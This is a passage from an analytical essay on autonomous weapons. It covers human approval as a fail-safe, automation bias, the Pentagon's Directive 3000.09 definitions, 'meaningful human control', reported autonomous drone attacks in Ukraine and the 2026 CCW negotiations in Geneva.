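An American aircrew over Serbia in 1999 did all three at once. They were steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar when they saw what looked like a church steeple, and they turned the bomb into an empty field three seconds before impact. Machines can often take over the steering without replacing the person's judgment. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases. It tracks and aims by itself and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, but a person still checks each target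 and presses a button before it fires.

Scharre's argument for combining people with machines relies partly on chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which a person and a program play as a team. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams were the best players in the world. He added in a footnote that people already contributed nothing in very fast games, and that the same would become true of slower games as programs improved. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, as he predicted.

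Chess is a poor analogy for the fail-safe role because the human player helped to find good moves, which is closer to the work of an essential operator, and because nothing unforeseen by the rules can happen on a chessboard. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is a better example. In 1983 he received a computer warning of five American missiles, reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm.

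But the evidence consists of cases like this one, and Scharre reports no experiment that compares human approval with full autonomy. He also describes a case in which people caused the failure. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over from the autopilot in 2009 when the aircraft was flying normally, misread its behaviour and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. These cases show that people can catch a machine's errors and can also make their own, but they don't show how often either happens.

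### When communications fail

A person can't act as a fail-safe without a way to reach the weapon, and an enemy can jam a drone's radio link. Scharre gives designers three options for what an uncrewed vehicle does next:

| Setting | Attacks | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that a person has already approved | Jamming and other non-lethal measures |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that a person has already approved | Limited, proportionate lethal force |
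| Fail-deadly | New targets that it finds itself | Lethal force |

A fail-deadly drone becomes a fully autonomous weapon when it loses its communications link, so an enemy could cause this change by jamming the link. Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous setting may sometimes be justified, but he is unsure that militaries need the fail-deadly one for attack. Jamming rarely cuts off all communication, and a person in a nearby aircraft might still be able to approve targets over a short-range link.

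### Whether approval prevents anything

One objection is that people tend to approve whatever the machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. The Tornado case is an example. By Scharre's account, the Patriot was in semi-autonomous mode, so a person had to approve the shot, and the operator approved it. The Army's own investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

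Hawley thinks the problem goes beyond one badly trained crew. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and they lose the skills they would need to take over from it. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper. In 2017, he reported that training was still too short and that operational tests still produced errors like those of 2003. He does not want to abolish automation, because a crew that had to approve every shot could not cope with a large missile attack.

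Scharre accepts that people make such mistakes and that training must address them, but he argues that a person who fails to prevent the first error can still prevent the next. If nobody had been able to switch off the Patriot, it might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft, since the faults behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred.

The events of 2003 support this reply only in part. Commanders did respond to the Tornado's loss, but the standby procedure they introduced contributed to the loss of the Hornet ten days later. The Air Force then barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and there were no further launches in the campaign. People did stop the shootdowns, but only by taking the weapon largely out of action, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came. The remedy has since narrowed. According to the Congressional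 Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the Army no longer uses the automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has it.

More recent evidence comes mostly from software that recommends targets to people, rather than from weapons that choose their own. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system called Lavender, which was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Keating also describes an error that someone caught during the 2026 war with Iran. An analyst using AI had wrongly reported nuclear components on a Chinese ship, and American forces were preparing to board it, with aircraft already in the air, when the mistake was discovered.

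On the first day of that war, an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody had caught the error, which Keating writes was probably caused by outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting platform. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but the extent of the AI's role remains unsettled. If Petraeus is right, the missiles were semi-autonomous and hit the target a person had approved.

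Human approval has a poor record even without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, when snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all agreed. The platoon fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make the decision, with software to flag contradictions in the evidence.

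Scharre's reply also holds only if there is enough time between one error and the next. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably checking targets in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long each target was checked. But at that pace, forces can strike hundreds more targets before anyone learns that the first strike was a mistake. If several of those targets were chosen using the same outdated data, approving each one separately does little to stop the error from being repeated.

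## Turning the distinction into a rule

Anyone who writes a rule about autonomous weapons has to say which weapons it covers. They can go by complexity, covering "autonomous" machines but not merely "automated" ones, or by who chooses the targets, as Scharre and Horowitz do. Governments and UN officials have tried both approaches.

### Going by complexity

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used complexity to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. He wrote that an automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable environment, while an autonomous one can function in an open environment under unstructured and changing circumstances. British doctrine set a much higher standard for autonomy. According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from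 the US Air Force's Air University, the Ministry of Defence in 2011 described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", with individual actions that "may not be" predictable.

Many people fear weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee, so a rule based on the distinction has an obvious appeal. Heyns's test and the British test give different results for the Harpy, which Scharre and Horowitz treat as a clear case of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy plausibly passes Heyns's test because it searches open country for radars whose positions nobody knows, but it fails the British test because it cannot understand a commander's intent. The Air University article objects that the British wording comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence, which states are very unlikely to want in a weapon. A government could therefore support a ban on such weapons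 without giving up anything it owned or planned to buy.

Britain has since changed its language. An article on The Cove quotes more recent British policy as calling for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". These terms describe what people do and don't mention the machine's intellect.

Heyns also relied on more than complexity. His formal definition followed the Pentagon's, which is based on selecting and engaging targets, and Scharre and Horowitz list it as similar to the American and Red Cross definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2021 position, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors find something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target or know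 exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

Scharre prefers target choice because, in his scheme, the boundaries between automatic, automated and autonomous are vague and a very simple machine can take over the decision to attack. There is also a legal reason, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* as an "accountability gap". If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong thing, possibly nobody will answer for the error, because the operator never chose that target. This can happen whether the weapon runs on a neural network or on a few simple rules.

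### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon has used target choice as its criterion since Directive 3000.09 took effect in November 2012. The original text, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it, covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A 2017 change to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012) only updated titles and references. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) replaced it in January 2023 and changed "a human operator" to "an operator". The core of the policy did not change, according to the department's own account, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

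The table compares the 2015 CNAS definitions with the 2023 wording from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

| | Directive 3000.09 | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | "Can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator | "Intended to select and engage targets" that no human has decided on |
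| Semi-autonomous weapon | "Intended to only engage" targets or groups that an operator has selected | Intended to engage only targets or groups that a human has decided on |
| Fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions | Named as examples of semi-autonomous weapons | Semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the target |
| Mines | Outside the directive | Set aside as a special case |

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do, so a single weapon can meet both definitions. A Phalanx gun whose crew approves every shot is autonomous because it can still select targets by itself, and semi-autonomous because the crew intends it to fire only at targets they have approved. Scharre and Horowitz avoid the overlap by writing "intended" into both definitions. The drawback is that an inspector could at least try to test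 what a weapon can do, but not what its owner intends.

On its own, the phrase "can select and engage" might also cover homing missiles, if one thinks they select their targets. The directive avoids this by classifying them as semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons. Naming categories is less elegant than sorting every weapon by one principle, but it lets a procurement officer apply the directive without first deciding what "select" means.

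Such flaws are tolerable in the directive because a weapon's class decides only how closely officials examine it. Lawfare points out that the policy bans no type of weapon and only requires extra scrutiny above a certain degree of autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered system before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". If officials put a weapon in the wrong class, they either review it unnecessarily or skip a required review. Under a treaty ban, the same mistake could decide whether a country may own the weapon.

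People have misunderstood even this modest rule. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people who worked there believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

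Noah Tan argued in Just Security that July for updating the Pentagon's definitions without overhauling them. Tan's premise was that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed how little people agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies go further. They would extend the definition beyond drones and munitions to the software that commands them, arguing that software increasingly determines what to strike and when.

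Their proposed definition covers an agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but they then describe it more broadly, as bringing in any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". Software that only recommends targets fits the second description but not the first, because a person still has to approve the strike. Some legislators want rules that cover such software directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. A Senate committee has approved more detailed rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

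### Meaningful human control

A regulator could also set a standard for the people who use a weapon, regardless of its class. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it had become a major theme by the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Many supporters of a ban liked the standard because they expected autonomous weapons to fail to meet it.

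Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a definition the phrase would be an empty platitude, and would only move the argument on to what "meaningful" means. After looking at how armed forces use existing weapons, they proposed three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
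- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

They set their standard with current practice in mind. By that standard, a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide and knows the enemy aircraft only through sensors and computers has meaningful human control.

Supporters of the idea disagree about its legal role. Some see it as a way to ensure weapons comply with the existing laws of war. Others see it as a new principle with the same standing as proportionality, so that a weapon able to obey every existing rule would still be illegal without it. Horowitz and Scharre are closer to the first view. They ask what problem the extra principle would solve, and report three answers from its supporters: keeping someone accountable, keeping moral judgments with people, and preventing weapons that are lawful when they work but disastrous when they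 fail.

As worded, none of the three components requires a person to choose the specific target. A crew that sends a Harpy over a patch of sea where the only radars are on enemy warships might well satisfy all three. An officer who approves a list of targets without examining it fails the first, even if the missiles then fired are semi-autonomous. A rule built on meaningful human control would therefore permit some autonomous weapons and forbid some uses of semi-autonomous ones. That may be an advantage, but many of the phrase's supporters had in mind a ban on autonomous weapons.

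War on the Rocks also published a proposal to stop describing humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop and refer instead to human judgment before deployment. The argument is that the word "loop" suggests continuous oversight, which people do not have even over many conventional weapons.

### Whether to ban before defining

Scharre and Horowitz accepted in 2015 that states negotiating over a weapon will always argue about the scope of the agreement. But they thought a lack of clarity about basic terms was "a recipe for disaster", and complained that the campaign against killer robots was seeking a ban without a clear definition of its own.

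Scharre did not reject rules altogether, and in *Army of None* he set out several alternatives to a complete ban, including a ban only on autonomous weapons that target people and a general principle about human judgment in war. When the Pentagon revised its directive, Scharre (2023) published an annotated copy explaining the changes.

Those who want rules immediately answer that the weapons will be developed before the definitions are agreed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) followed the Pentagon's decision in February to reject the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards by itself, and urged governments to act through the UN. One company's conditions did not bind the Pentagon, but this is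 weaker evidence about whether a treaty would, since the United States would have to join it first.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a more specific case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violating the law, because they might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces and armed groups might also acquire such weapons. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, much like the narrower ban Scharre listed as an option.

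The rule would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can change status. It may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. Under this rule, a Harpy that searches for military radars might remain legal, but a similar weapon that searches for soldiers would not, even though both choose their own targets.

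### Reported use in Ukraine

The 2015 paper relied on the premise that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two attacks that seem to contradict that premise.

About two years earlier, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The account comes from a *New Scientist* report and from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian who makes the drones and so has an interest in their reputation. He said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. *Ars Technica* described the attack as a one-time test. If the operators picked only the area, the drones were autonomous under the CNAS definition. If they knew that a particular group of soldiers was in that field, Scharre and Horowitz might call the drones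 semi-autonomous, as they did with the skeets that attack a column of tanks.

In the other attack, in July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Castellanos-Jankiewicz relies on a *New York Times* report from August. Forensic analysis found that the drone had flown with no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators chose "a target category, not a victim".

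How to classify the drone still depends on what its operators meant it to attack. If they sent it to the tanks at one known petrol station, they had chosen a specific target, and the drone was a semi-autonomous weapon that missed. If they told it to look for propane tanks across a wide area, it was autonomous. The civilians' deaths are equally grave in either case, and nobody intended them.

Bondar and Mande give mixed evidence on how common such weapons have become. They write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, and that a typical strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people. But later in the paper they say Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". Automatic target recognition, at least, is routine in Ukraine.

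The premise is still true if "generally" means that most weapons in use are not autonomous, and Scharre and Horowitz always allowed for rare exceptions. But it has become a poor reason for rejecting definitions that cover existing weapons. If armies keep buying autonomous weapons, the premise will count against any definition that correctly identifies them.

### The Geneva draft and the 2026 conference

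Since 2023 the CCW's expert group has had a mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the agenda for the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair's working text of May 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system, in substance, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Paragraph 25 of the July 2026 draft still characterises these weapons, in terms the ICRC calls "workable and principled" and wants states to keep unchanged. Elsewhere the draft refers to the weapons' "identification, selection and engagement functions", so it too describes them by what they do to a target rather than by how intelligent they are.

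The May 2025 wording is closer to the Pentagon's "can" than to the CNAS "intended", and adding "identify" makes it broader than either. Read literally, it might cover a missile that locks on after launch, because the missile has to identify an aircraft or ship by itself. States would then need an exemption like the Pentagon's.

The draft still takes complexity into account, through conditions that weapons must meet. One paragraph forbids the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Another calls for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A simple loitering weapon could meet these conditions when one that learns does not, although both choose their own targets. This seems a better use of complexity than the old British one, because nobody has to decide where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins.

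Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a gap in the group's later report. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but once an enemy jams a drone, the only human control left is the instructions it received before launch. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states agreed, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the 128 parties that Ziegler (2026) counts in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. During the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots put support for a legally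 binding instrument at 98 states (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the final night. Delegates began with a "framework protocol", then tried a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they had a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the other phrase.

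The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its legal status. Work will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the result. In Løvold's account, the delegates spent their last hours arguing over whether to accept binding rules at all, and the definition of an autonomous weapon did not prevent them from agreeing.
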